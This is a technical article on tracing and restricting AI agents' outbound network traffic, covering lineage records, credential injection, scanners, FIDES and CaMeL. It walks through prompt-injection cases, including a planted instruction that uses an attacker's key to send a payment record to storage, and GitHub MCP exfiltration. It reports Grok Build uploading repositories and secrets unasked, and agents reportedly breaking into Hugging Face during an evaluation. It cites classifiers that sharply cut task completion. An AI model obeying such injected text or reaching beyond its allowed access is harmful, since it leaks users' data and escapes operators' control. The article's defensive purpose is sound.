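OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions standardize the names of spans and their attributes so that one program can read another's traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. Separate conventions cover calls to the model. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists four attributes: the method (such as `tools/call`), the protocol version, the address of a resource and the session ID. The session ID is much less useful now that MCP has dropped sessions.

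These conventions have "Development" status, so names may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. An operator should therefore record which version each program uses.

Software already supports part of this. In March, Kludex (2026) added tracing to MCP's Python library in *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests*. The library passes the trace context along, but records spans only if the developer sets up OpenTelemetry. According to *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, the Strands Agents framework adds the context to outgoing calls, but its server-side support covers only servers in the same process. Docker's agent runtime also sends the context in `_meta`, according to pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026). However,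 the audit records of another Docker product have no field for the identifier.

The conventions describe what an agent did, but not why a policy allowed it. Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for gateways and similar proxies, would add this. In its example, an agent calls a tool named `delete_customer_data` and sends the ID of its tool-call span to the gateway, which uses it as the parent of its own span. Below that, the gateway adds a span for the policy check and another that names the deciding rule. No rule allowed this call, so the name is `default-deny`. The attribute `security_rule.implicit` marks the refusal as the gateway's built-in fallback, to distinguish it from any rule an operator has given the same name.

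For an allowed call, the same span would contain the name of the allow rule. That would put the tool call and the rule in one tree, which is better than joining two logs afterwards. Gateways may also add spans for rules they evaluated that did not decide the outcome, which would help with overlapping rules. The `event.outcome` attribute is easy to misread. In the refused call it is `success` because the check itself worked, and the `deny` is in `event.action`.

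In the proposal, each request also carries a user ID and an agent ID in the `baggage` header, which accompanies `traceparent`. If a tool forwards `baggage` to an outside host, that host receives the IDs too. A proxy that decrypts the request can log the IDs and then remove them.

### From the connection back to the document

After linking a connection to a tool call, an investigator still has to find what led the model to make the call. In their November proposal, Shah and Kathrotia address this with lineage fields, which record where each piece of text came from and where it went.

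Code around the model divides the text into segments and gives each one an ID, a content hash and two labels, one for how far to trust its source and one for how sensitive the segment is. Whenever text moves, the code records which segments went in and which came out. The output of one record is the input to another, so an investigator can follow the records backwards.

| Event | Main fields |
|---|---|
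| A message or tool output reaches the model | Source, labels and hash of each segment, and the tool call that produced it |
| The agent calls a tool | Tool, arguments, source segments and their labels, permission or approval used, time |
| The agent delegates to a sub-agent | Task, source segments and their labels, permissions passed on, and the result with its labels |

The delegation record matters because a sub-agent may run in the same process as its parent. If the invoice agent hands a vendor lookup to such a sub-agent, the process number won't distinguish the two. The record shows which task the parent delegated, and code can use it to check that the sub-agent received no permission the parent lacked. The sub-agent's spans should also continue the parent's trace.

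Shah and Kathrotia tested 240 simulated runs, half of which had a planted fault. The full records identified the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. Without the lineage fields, this fell to 48.3%, a larger drop than from removing any other group of fields they tested. Ordinary OpenTelemetry spans identified the step in only 10.8% of the faulty runs and raised a false alarm in 35% of the fault-free runs.

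That is decent evidence that lineage helps with the kinds of fault they planted, including injected instructions and misuse of a sub-agent's permissions. It is weaker evidence about real investigations, and they acknowledge that live agents need broader testing. They also did not test links to network connections. Their record of a tool call includes the arguments but has no field for the connections the tool opens, so an operator would still need one of the identifiers above.

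The runtime should record the source of each segment, which should never be taken from the text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a replay study in which one planted line of false source information got past a simple check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that the runtime had issued prevented this.

Lineage is also limited because a language model reads everything in its context before it produces a call, and the surrounding code cannot observe which parts mattered. The safe choice is to list every segment the model had read, but then the record shows only what could have influenced the call. In the example, call 41 would list the invoice document, which contains a suspicious upload link, as a source. An investigator might conclude that the link caused the upload, when the helper library had started it on its own.

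The call's arguments help to separate the two. If the upload address appears in them, the model passed it to the tool, and the lineage may lead to the document the address came from. If the arguments contain only `V-208`, the investigator should look first at the tool's code.

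## Private data and credentials that reach tools

Private data can leave through a connection that the agent had good reason to open. Linking the connection to its tool call explains why the agent contacted the host, but to judge the risk of a leak, an operator also needs to know what data each tool can reach and what data its requests contain.

### How private data enters a call

The model writes the arguments for each tool call and can include anything in its context, such as a bank account number in the free-text field of a vendor lookup. That number usually comes from an earlier tool result. After one payment lookup, the payment record stays in the model's context for every later call, including calls to unrelated tools.

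A tool's own code can also read files. If the vendor tool runs in a folder that holds last year's invoices, it can send them even if no file name appears in the arguments. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials.

Environment variables are the other common source. If the operator sets the finance tool's key in one, every program the tool starts normally receives the key too. The runtime's record of the call may not include the files or variables that the tool's code read.

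### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

These routes are most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally. Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from such an agent, because the attacker's text can direct it to find the private data and send it out.

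Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a way for private data to leave, even if the tool only loads an image. A link also counts, because the data leaves when the user clicks it.

A single tool can give an agent access to private data, expose it to an attacker's text, and provide a way to send the data out. In Willison's example, GitHub's MCP server could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and so expose the private data to the attacker. All of this traffic goes to GitHub, so an allowlist containing only GitHub would not have blocked it.

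Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of leak. The vendors fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This is some evidence that this route is the easiest part of the combination to remove. But someone who combines tools from several sources has no vendor to block it for them, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

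The invoice agent can't follow that advice and still do its job, because it has to read both payment records and vendors' documents. Its operator can only restrict the agent's outbound connections and reduce the data that could pass through them. The combination describes theft by an outsider, but data can also leak without one if a model misunderstands a request or the agent's own software sends more than its user expects.

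### A correct "allow" for somebody else's account

Suppose the invoice agent archives documents with an online storage service, `storage.example`. The agent's operator adds a rule, `allow-storage`, that permits uploads to one path on that host. A key in the request's `x-auth-token` header determines which account receives the file.

A planted instruction now asks the agent to send a copy of the payment record to "the auditor's archive" and supplies a key for the attacker's account. If the agent complies, the upload has the same host, method and path as a legitimate one. The proxy's record would include these fields:

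```json
{
  "what": { "method": "POST", "path": "/v1/files" },
  "where": { "host": "storage.example", "port": 443 },
  "policy": { "matched_allow": ["allow-storage"], "decision": "allow" },
  "effect": "forwarded"
}
```

Every field in the log entry is correct. The rule matched, and the operator intended the agent to use this service. The upload differs from a normal one only in its key, which a log should not contain in readable form. Shared hosting, described earlier, puts the customer's name in the host name or path, where a more exact rule can check it, but no rule about the host, method or path can distinguish this upload from a normal one.

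Anthropic notes in its deployment guide that an agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's allowlist, so the list should contain only the domains the agent needs. A shorter list reduces the number of services an attacker could use. But if a listed service accepts uploads from many customers, the list can't control which customer receives the data.

An agent can also use an allowed service's own network access, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Anthropic advises operators who give an agent broad credentials for an allowed domain to make sure the agent can't use that domain to trigger other network requests. Before adding a service to the list, an operator should check what it can do on a customer's behalf. A service that only returns vendor records is much safer than one that fetches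 web addresses or runs code.

### What Grok Build sent in July 2026

Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, shows how much data can leave through a host that the agent needs. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher cereblab routed traffic from version 0.2.93 through a proxy that decrypted it. The tests used the researcher's own machine, an ordinary consumer login and fake secrets.

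The researcher cereblab put a file with a unique marker in a code repository and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build still uploaded the repository as a git bundle, a single file that contains a project's committed files and their history. cereblab rebuilt the project from the captured upload and found the marker and the history of all four commits. Repeating the test on a second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

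In another test, cereblab used a 12 GB repository of random files that the model never read. Requests to the model totaled 192 KB, while storage uploads reached 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much. The true upload total may have been higher, because cereblab stopped the capture while uploads were still running. xAI's server accepted every storage request, and uploads continued even after the account reached its usage limit and the server began refusing requests to the model for that reason.

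When Grok Build read a `.env` file, which developers often use for keys and passwords, it sent the planted fake API key and database password to the model unredacted. It also packed them into an archive bound for storage. cereblab notes that the fake values didn't look like real keys, so the test doesn't rule out a filter for recognizable key formats.

Turning off the "Improve the model" privacy setting did not stop the upload, and the server's settings still included `trace_upload_enabled: true`. The option only controlled whether xAI could train on the data. cereblab explicitly reports no finding that xAI had done so.

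The model requests and the captured uploads went to the same host, `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`, at different paths. An operator who allowed that host for the model to work would have allowed both, and a proxy that read only host names would have correctly logged each as allowed. A proxy that decrypted the traffic could have permitted the model requests to `/v1/responses` and refused the uploads to `/v1/storage`. Rules about tools would not have stopped the uploads, because the agent runtime collected the files itself, without a tool call.

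None of these tests involved an attacker either. The private data left because of how the maker had built the product, so an operator who checked only for Willison's combination would have missed the problem.

cereblab's first attempt at measuring the traffic is also instructive. A monitor that watched one process recorded less than 1 MB, and the researcher concluded that the large uploads were failing. That was wrong. The monitor had missed a separate upload process, as well as uploads that went directly to Google's storage service. The later captures, taken at a proxy, replaced that conclusion. It is a good reason to measure egress at the exit and not from inside the program under suspicion.

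### After the findings

On 13 July the same version of Grok Build stopped making storage requests. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) reports that cereblab captured no uploads in six retests and that the server now returned `disable_codebase_upload: true`. Users had not installed anything, so xAI had made the change on its own servers. Version 0.2.99 still contained the upload code, so xAI could have turned uploads back on the same way.

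xAI also added a `/privacy` command. When cereblab tested it, the command turned out to control how long xAI kept data, and it did not block what Grok Build sent. Elon Musk promised that the company would delete everything users had uploaded. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), it was unclear how customers could verify this, or how many of them the uploads had affected.

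On 15 July xAI published Grok Build's source code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found remnants of the upload code that seemed to be disabled, including a function that now returned only an error. Published code is better evidence than a setting on a server, though users still have to trust that the program they install was built from that code.

Willison quotes a user who reported that Grok Build had uploaded an entire home directory, including SSH keys and a password manager's database, but this more serious claim remains unverified. Separately, a commenter on cereblab's page found log entries for a session that treated a home directory as the repository, and they show uploads being queued on the commenter's machine. cereblab does not accept the queue as evidence that data left the machine, because it empties whether an upload succeeds or fails. Gergely's headline,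 *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, also goes further than cereblab's captures, which establish uploads of a repository's tracked files and history.

Grok Build seems to have been unusual in sending a repository bundle. The Hacker News reports that in cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and Codex sent none. Gemini sent none while idle, but reached a usage limit before it finished a realistic task. All of these tools still send the files they open to a remote model.

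The Hacker News advises former Grok Build users to replace any credential that the tool had read, that was in a tracked file, or that was anywhere in the git history. Deleting a password from the current version of a file does not remove it from the history, so the bundle would still have contained it.

### Which defence covers which leak

No single control covers all of these cases. The table sets four defences beside the leaks they address.

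| Leak | Defence | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| A tool or agent reveals a secret key | Credential injection | Anything the key lets the agent fetch or send |
| A request contains a recognizable secret or far too much data | Content scanning and data budgets | Small amounts of private text with no fixed format |
| A tool sends data that it never needed | Data minimization | Data that the task does need |
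| The model passes private data to a recipient who shouldn't have it | Information-flow control | Facts that someone can infer from the agent's choice of calls |

### Adding the key at the proxy

In credential injection, the proxy adds the secret key to an outgoing request, so the agent never holds the key. A planted instruction cannot make the agent reveal the key, because it is not in the sandbox.

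Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) introduced a version of this on 13 April. Its outbound Workers are small programs that run outside a sandbox, on the same machine, and handle its web requests. The operator writes a function for each host. Adapted to the storage service, Cloudflare's sample would look like this:

```js
class InvoiceSandbox extends Sandbox {
  static outboundByHost = {
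    "storage.example": (request, env, ctx) => {
      const headers = new Headers(request.headers);
      headers.set("x-auth-token", env.STORAGE_KEY);
      return fetch(request, { headers });
    }
  }
}
```

The function copies the request's headers, sets the operator's key and forwards the request. The `set` command replaces any value the header already had, so even if the agent sent the attacker's key, the payment record would go into the operator's own account. This closes the gap left by the allow rule, provided the service doesn't also accept keys in another header or in the URL.

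Cloudflare compares this with two alternatives. A long-lived key in an environment variable or file is the simplest, but Cloudflare calls it the least secure because a compromised sandbox can leak it. An identity token is better because the agent exchanges it for a short-lived access token, but many services don't support it. An outbound Worker requires no special support from the service. It also lets the operator look up a different key for each sandbox or allow only `GET` requests.

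The agent can still use the key, however. If the finance key can read every payment in the company, an agent under an attacker's influence can read them all too. The operator therefore needs a key with narrow permissions, or a function that adds the key only to certain requests. The function should not add the key to requests for any path where the service returns the request's headers, since the response would expose the key to the agent.

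Injection does not protect the bank details, because they are content, not credentials. For HTTPS, injection generally requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic, which has the drawbacks described earlier. The key for the model provider can be an exception. Anthropic lets an operator set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` so that Claude Code sends its model requests to the operator's proxy in plain text. The proxy can then add the key without a special certificate.

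Cloudflare also describes changing the rules partway through a task. A sandbox can download the software packages it needs from GitHub and npm, and then lose access to both. An operator could similarly avoid having all of Willison's three ingredients present at once by loading private data only after outbound access is cut off. That suits a job that ends with a report for someone inside the company, but the invoice agent needs its APIs throughout.

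### Scanning requests and limiting their size

The open-source proxy Pipelock takes almost the opposite approach. According to Help Net Security, the agent holds the secrets but can reach the network only through the proxy, which has no access to them. All traffic between the two goes through a scanner.

Injection is better for keys because a sandbox can't leak a key it doesn't contain. A scanner can stop a key only if it recognizes it. Scanning is more useful for data the agent must read to do its work, such as account numbers.

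Version 2.3.0 looks for 48 patterns, including API keys, access tokens and financial account numbers. It first decodes text in several common formats, so a program can't hide a key by converting it to base64 or hexadecimal. Other layers check for unusually long URLs and for random-looking text in paths and subdomains, since either can be a sign that someone has packed data into an address.

A string of digits can look like an account number by chance, so Pipelock also has four checksum tests. One of them, mod-97, is the test for international bank account numbers (IBANs). The test moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11, and so on up to Z, which is 35) and reads the result as one large number *N*. The IBAN is valid only if

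*N mod 97 = 1*

meaning that *N* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Only about one random string in 97 passes, which removes most false alarms. The test can't tell whether the recipient is entitled to a valid number, though. If the invoice agent has to send some account numbers to the finance API, the operator needs a different rule for that host.

Scanners also miss private information that has no pattern. For example, they would find nothing to match in a sentence saying that a vendor asked for early payment because it can't meet payroll, but leaking that sentence could harm the vendor more than leaking an account number.

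Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch "95% of attacks", and calls that a failing grade in web security. Simple arithmetic supports this view. If a filter stops each attempt with probability 0.95, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

which passes one half at 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than this. The formula says nothing about Pipelock in particular, for which Help Net Security gives no detection rates.

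A scanner can also stop legitimate work. Pipelock blocks requests that it can't parse or finish checking in time, oversized bodies, and compressed content that it can't scan. This is a sensible default for protecting bank details, and it would presumably have stopped Grok Build's git bundles, whose contents are compressed. But it could also stop the invoice agent from archiving a compressed file.

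Filters for incoming text can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, tested a classifier that ended an agent's run when it detected a prompt injection in a tool's output. Even without an attack, the agent completed only about 37% of its tasks on average, compared with 84% without the classifier. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in runs with attacks, a detector reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 61% to 32%. Pipelock checks responses against 25 patterns instead, so its false alarm rate may be very different.

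**Data budgets.** Pipelock can also limit the amount of data sent to each domain, regardless of what the data contains. In cereblab's large test, a 10 MB budget for the Grok host would have easily covered the 192 KB of model requests, but not even one of the 75 MB pieces in which the repository was uploaded.

Budgets work much less well for small amounts of valuable data. The git bundle in cereblab's first repository test was only 152 KB, less than the model traffic in the large test, so the same budget would have let the whole project through. That budget would also allow about 450,000 IBANs of 22 characters each. A budget is useful for limiting the worst case, but an operator should set it from the agent's normal traffic and not expect it to protect individual records.

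### Giving each tool only the data it needs

A tool can't leak data it never receives. AgentSandbox, a design by Zhang and colleagues, therefore separates the user's long-term data from the agent that deals with outside services.

A persistent agent holds the user's profile and never contacts outside services directly. For each task, the system starts a temporary agent and discards it afterwards. A data minimizer between the two agents controls which parts of the profile the temporary agent receives. A firewall then checks messages between the temporary agent and outside services, and another filter checks the temporary agent's results before they return to the persistent agent.

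In one example, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised hotel service tries to get the user's social security number. The temporary agent can't reveal the number because the minimizer never gave it to the agent, since booking a hotel doesn't require it. Discarding the agent afterward also prevents a planted instruction from affecting later tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one standard attack text. The share of successful attacks fell from an average of 44.35% across the four task suites to 4.34%. Without attacks, the agent completed 82.00% of tasks with AgentSandbox and 83.81% with no defence. The drop in completion was larger for banking tasks under attack, which are closest to the invoice agent's work. The agent completed 67.36% of these with AgentSandbox and 78.47% without it.

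The results are promising, but Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. The figures cover all the components together, so they don't show how much the data minimizer contributed. The minimizer follows a policy written as prompts, which the system refines based on task outcomes, so it can misjudge what a task needs in a way that fixed code would not.

The invoice agent can use a simpler approach. Its tools have fixed jobs, so a developer can decide in advance which fields each one receives. The vendor lookup can accept a vendor number in a strict format and no free-text note. The finance server can return a payment's status and amount but leave out the account number. These limits are ordinary code that a person can review in a few minutes.

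Data minimization can't remove private data that the task needs. An agent that checks whether an invoice shows the right bank account needs some access to the correct number, and if that number is in the model's context, the model can copy it into another tool call.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control tracks data as the agent works and checks whether each recipient may have it. The lineage fields described earlier record similar information for investigators, but here the runtime uses that information to block calls that would send data to a recipient not allowed to have it.

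*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called FIDES, which gives every piece of data a label with two parts. The first part marks the data as trusted (*T*) or untrusted (*U*), depending on whether an attacker could have written it. The second is the set *S* of people or services that may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted. Only those who may read every part may read the result:

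*S = S₁ ∩ S₂*

Before a tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two main rules:

- **Consequential actions.** The agent may take an action with real effects only if nothing untrusted influenced it.
- **Confidentiality.** The agent may send data to a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. If *R* is the set of the channel's readers, the rule is *R ⊆ S*.

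Suppose an outside contractor runs the vendor API, and a trusted payment record may be read only by the accounts team and the finance API. If the agent tries to put the record's bank account number in a vendor lookup, the runtime refuses the call because the contractor could read the number but isn't a permitted reader. It would allow the same tool to contact the same host with the vendor number alone. An allowlist can't make this distinction because it applies to the destination, not the data.

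### Keeping labels from blocking everything

The simplest version of this scheme soon becomes unusable because, as with lineage records, the software has to assume that the model's output depends on everything it has read. Once the model has read the payment record, everything it writes has the record's label, and the runtime would refuse even a plain lookup of `V-208`. Similarly, everything the model writes after reading a vendor's document is untrusted.

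FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the model. If a tool's result would make the label of the conversation more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The payment check would go like this:

1. The user asks the agent to look up payment P-1042 and vendor V-208.
2. The agent calls `get_payment`. FIDES stores the record and gives the model the name `#get_payment_0`.
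3. The model calls `lookup_vendor` with `V-208`, which it took from the user's request. The model has not read the payment record, so its label doesn't apply and the call can proceed.
4. If the model instead passes `#get_payment_0` to the vendor tool, FIDES fills in the record together with its label, and the confidentiality rule blocks the call.

Some tasks require the model to learn something about hidden data. FIDES can pass the variable holding that data to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. A narrower format limits how much information an attacker can pass through the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. An operator can therefore write a policy that accepts a yes-or-no answer derived from an untrusted document but refuses free text.

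A planted instruction can do harm by changing even a one-bit answer, such as turning "no" into "yes" when the question is whether an invoice is genuine. The operator should consider what the agent will do with each possible answer, as well as the answer's length.

FIDES also does not prevent some indirect leaks. If the agent contacts the vendor API only when a payment is overdue, the contractor can infer from the contact that the payment is overdue, even though the request contained no part of the record. Costa and colleagues exclude this kind of leak from their guarantee, along with leaks through timing and the length of network messages. They argue that blocking the first kind would in effect require forbidding calls to tools with publicly visible effects after any call that may read secrets.

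Somebody also has to assign the labels, and a wrong label produces a wrong decision. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, which may be unwise when a stranger wrote the MCP server. Like other checks on tool calls, it would not stop the helper library's upload.

### How well FIDES and CaMeL work

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues turned off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES.

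With enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Hiding data therefore made the checks less disruptive, and the stronger model handled the hidden data better. With enforcement off, FIDES's added mechanisms reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from the processing of untrusted data. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a Python program that contains the tool calls. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. An instruction planted in the untrusted text might change the content of a variable, but it can't add a step to the program.

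*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says that CaMeL causes a comparatively modest loss of useful work and is substantially more secure than filtering the agent's tools or marking untrusted text in the prompt. It also identifies a weakness in multi-agent systems. If an email agent's planning model reads a planted instruction directly, the instruction can change the plan so that the agent sends private information to the attacker. CaMeL protects an agent only while untrusted text stays away from the planning model, and a request from another agent may well contain such text.

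Most of these results come from AgentDojo, which has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a task in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill, but the attack text overwrites the bill's details in the file. No agent could complete that task, even if it resisted the attack, so scores for useful work under attack are too low on such tasks. This flaw matters less for FIDES's perfect score against attacks, but stopping every attack in a fixed set is still weaker evidence than stopping an attacker who studies the policy and adapts.

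FIDES and CaMeL both require changes to how an agent plans. An operator with a few fixed tools can get part of the benefit with less effort by having the finance server return a reference instead of the account number:

```json
{ "id": "P-1042", "status": "scheduled", "amount": 840, "account_ref": "acct-17" }
```

A second tool on the same server, `check_account`, could take `acct-17` and the number printed on an invoice, and return only whether that number matches the stored one. The model would never have the stored number, so no planted instruction could make it paste that number into a vendor lookup. The server should limit how many numbers the agent may try against one reference, because unlimited guesses could eventually reveal the account number.

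## Using the records to narrow an agent's access

An operator rarely knows every destination an agent will need before it starts work. Records of the agent's requests show which rules are missing and which are unused. A person still has to determine what each request was for, because the records also include requests the agent should never have made.

### A trial in audit mode

The first step is to run the agent in audit mode with a short allowlist, as Imam does with the invoice agent's two rules. In the policy file, the outer `mode` is set to `Blocking` and the inner `mode`, under `egressPolicy`, to `Audit`. Only the inner one controls the network, but an operator who sees `Blocking` at the top could easily think the network rules are being enforced.

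Audit mode saves time because the agent can finish its task. Under enforcement, a task may stop at the first refused connection, so each run might reveal only one missing host. But in audit mode, anything the agent sends during the trial really does leave the network. Imam calls for a test project and endpoints that the operator controls, and the payment records should be fake too.

Microsoft's egress controls were in preview when Imam wrote, but Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, lists them as generally available for hosted agents on 24 November. Imam's sample uses a preview version of the policy format from May, so an operator should compare it with the current format before copying the sample into production.

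The trial only works if the policy is attached to the agent. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, as of June 2026, the agent's definition has to give the policy's full resource ID. If the definition has a `rai_config` section without a policy name, Foundry applies a default policy instead. If the whole section is missing, the agent runs without a policy. These instructions cover content filters and are older than the egress controls, but Imam puts the network rules in the same kind of policy. The operator can fetch the agent's definition and check the ID before the trial starts.

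### Deciding on each refused call

The trial tasks should resemble the real work, including its awkward parts, such as an invoice in a foreign currency or a vendor missing from the database. Suppose the operator runs 60 invoices and finds three destinations that enforcement would have refused:

| Destination | Invoices that led to a request | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `stats.example` | 60 | A library reports how often people use it | Keep refusing |
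| `rates.example` | 7 | The payment tool converts currencies | Add a rule |
| The upload host | 1 | A link in a vendor's document | Keep refusing and investigate |

The busiest destination is one the agent doesn't need, so traffic volume is a poor guide to what access it needs. Counting tasks is also better than counting requests, because an agent that keeps retrying a failed upload of one bad document can make the destination look regularly needed.

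The new rule should cover only `rates.example`. Imam recommends exact host names because a reviewer can understand them without working out what a wildcard covers. If the product can check methods and paths, the rule can be narrower still, for example by allowing only `GET` requests for the page of daily rates.

Some refusals don't call for a new rule. NVIDIA documents the reasons OpenShell logs for refusing requests. `no matching policy` means no rule covered the request, so a new one might help. `l7 deny` means OpenShell refused the request under a rule about its content, so the operator should check the permitted methods and paths. If the hostname resolves to an address that OpenShell always blocks, no rule can allow access to it. A failed hostname lookup may be due to a typo.

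After adding the rule, the operator can run a second batch. If *n* randomly chosen invoices all finish without needing another host, then with 95% confidence the share of similar invoices that would need one is below

*1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

For 60 invoices, the bound is about 5%. That may be too high for an agent that handles thousands, so the operator might want a longer trial. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of invoice missing from the sample.

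The operator then switches the policy to Enforced mode and repeats the tasks, since a tool may behave differently once `stats.example` is unreachable. Finally, the operator tests one permitted and one forbidden host, as described earlier. For its separate sandbox service, Microsoft Azure recommends waiting a few seconds after saving a policy, because a test run too early may check the old rules.

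Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* describes a similar order for Agent Gateway, a proxy for agents' outbound traffic. The operator creates the authorization policies first and then switches to enforcement.

A trial mode can also still block some of an agent's traffic. On the data platform Databricks, dry-run mode logs requests that violate the policy without blocking them. But according to Databricks' *Manage network policies for serverless egress control*, the policy is still enforced on calls to outside models and MCP services unless the operator selects "All products". An operator who selects only "AI model serving" could unexpectedly see an agent's tools fail during the trial.

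### Measuring unused access

Rules also outlive their purpose. A simple measure of this is unused access, the share of granted rules with no recorded use in a period. If *G* is the set of allow rules and *n(r)* is the number of calls recorded under rule *r*, then

*U = |{ r ∈ G : n(r) = 0 }| / |G|*

Suppose the invoice agent now has ten rules, including the wildcard `allow-contoso` that a colleague added. The table shows invented counts for 90 days. The first column of counts comes from a log that records only the first matching rule, with the wildcard at the top of the list. The second comes from a log that records every matching rule. The last column counts, for each rule, the calls that only that rule allowed.

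| Rule | First match | Every match | Only this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allow-contoso` (`*.contoso.example`) | 2,140 | 2,140 | 35 |
| `allow-finance` | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| `allow-vendors` | 0 | 905 | 0 |
| `allow-model` | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| `allow-storage` | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| `allow-rates` | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| `allow-tax` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `allow-backup` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `allow-packages` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
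| `allow-old-vendors` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first log gives *U* = 6/10, or 60%, while the log of every match gives 40%. The finance and vendor rules appear unused in the first log because the wildcard hides them. If the operator deletes both, nothing breaks, but the agent keeps the broad rule and loses the two precise ones.

The last column shows how many recorded calls would fail if the operator removed only that row's rule. The operator has to recalculate the column after each removal. The finance rule has a zero there, but removing both it and the wildcard would make all 1,200 finance calls fail.

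The best change here is to find the host behind the wildcard's 35 other calls and replace the wildcard with an exact rule for that host. This narrows the agent's access more than any deletion in the table, but *U* stays at 40% because it counts a used wildcard rule the same as a used exact rule. *U* is therefore useful for finding rules to review, but it's a poor target to optimize.

The four remaining rules need a person's judgement. The agent no longer installs packages, and the company has shut down its old vendor service, so the rules for those two can be removed. The tax rule is for a yearly filing, and the backup rule is for days when the finance API is down. Removing them would bring little benefit and could cause a failure when they are needed.

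The length of the period matters for rules like these. If an agent needs a destination at random times, on average λ times a year, the chance of no use in *T* years is *e^(−λT)*. For a backup host needed on average twice a year, this is 61% over 90 days and 14% over a year. An operator should therefore write down why each rare rule exists and who can confirm that the agent still needs it.

In OpenShell, a count of how often an entry was used should include only lines marked `ALLOWED`. A refused request also carries an entry's name if the connection matched the entry but the method didn't, so a search for `policy:allow_finance` alone would count a blocked `POST` as a use.

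### Replaying old requests against new rules

Before removing a rule, the operator can run recorded requests through the proposed policy to see which decisions change. This is called replay. It shows which previously allowed requests the new policy would refuse, and so what might break, as well as any previously refused requests it would allow.

For the invoice agent, a replay without the wildcard would refuse the 35 calls to the other internal host. With the exact rule added, none of the recorded calls would fail.

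Agent Assembly, software for controlling agents, has a command, `aasm policy simulate`, that can test a narrower policy against recorded requests. As of June 2026, its *Enforce an egress policy* documents how the command reads a file of logged requests and reports how a policy would handle each one. The sample policy allows `api.openai.com` and `*.githubusercontent.com`. Of three recorded requests, the simulator allows the one to OpenAI and refuses one to an invented malicious host. It also refuses one to `raw.githubusercontent.com`, which the wildcard should cover.

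That last refusal is wrong because the simulator compares host names exactly, while the live proxy supports wildcards and would allow the request. Agent Assembly's documentation notes the mismatch and recommends checking such results against the proxy. A replay is only reliable if it uses the same matching code as the live system. An operator who trusted this one might add a rule that the agent doesn't need.

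Another risk of removing rules in Agent Assembly is that deleting the last allowlist entry allows access to every host, because the proxy treats an empty allowlist as no restriction.

Even an accurate replay can't show how an agent would have reacted to a refusal. If the new policy refuses the first request in a task, the agent might give up or try another approach, but the log contains only what it did after the request succeeded. Replay is also limited to the fields in the log, so an operator can't test a rule about a request's body if the log doesn't include it.

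The larger gap in replay is that it doesn't test new tasks. Suppose the accounts team starts buying from a vendor in another country, and the agent has to check a foreign tax register. No recorded request involves that register, so a replay would find no problem with a policy that blocks it. Replay is a good way to catch mistakes in a policy edit, but a trial with new tasks is still necessary when the agent's job changes.

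### When software suggests the rules

Cloud vendors already offer tools that draft network rules from past traffic. Snowflake, another data platform, has a *Network policy advisor* that recommends a policy based on past connections. A security administrator then tests the policy in a what-if simulation before activating it. The advisor covers only incoming connections, but the same steps would work equally well for outgoing ones.

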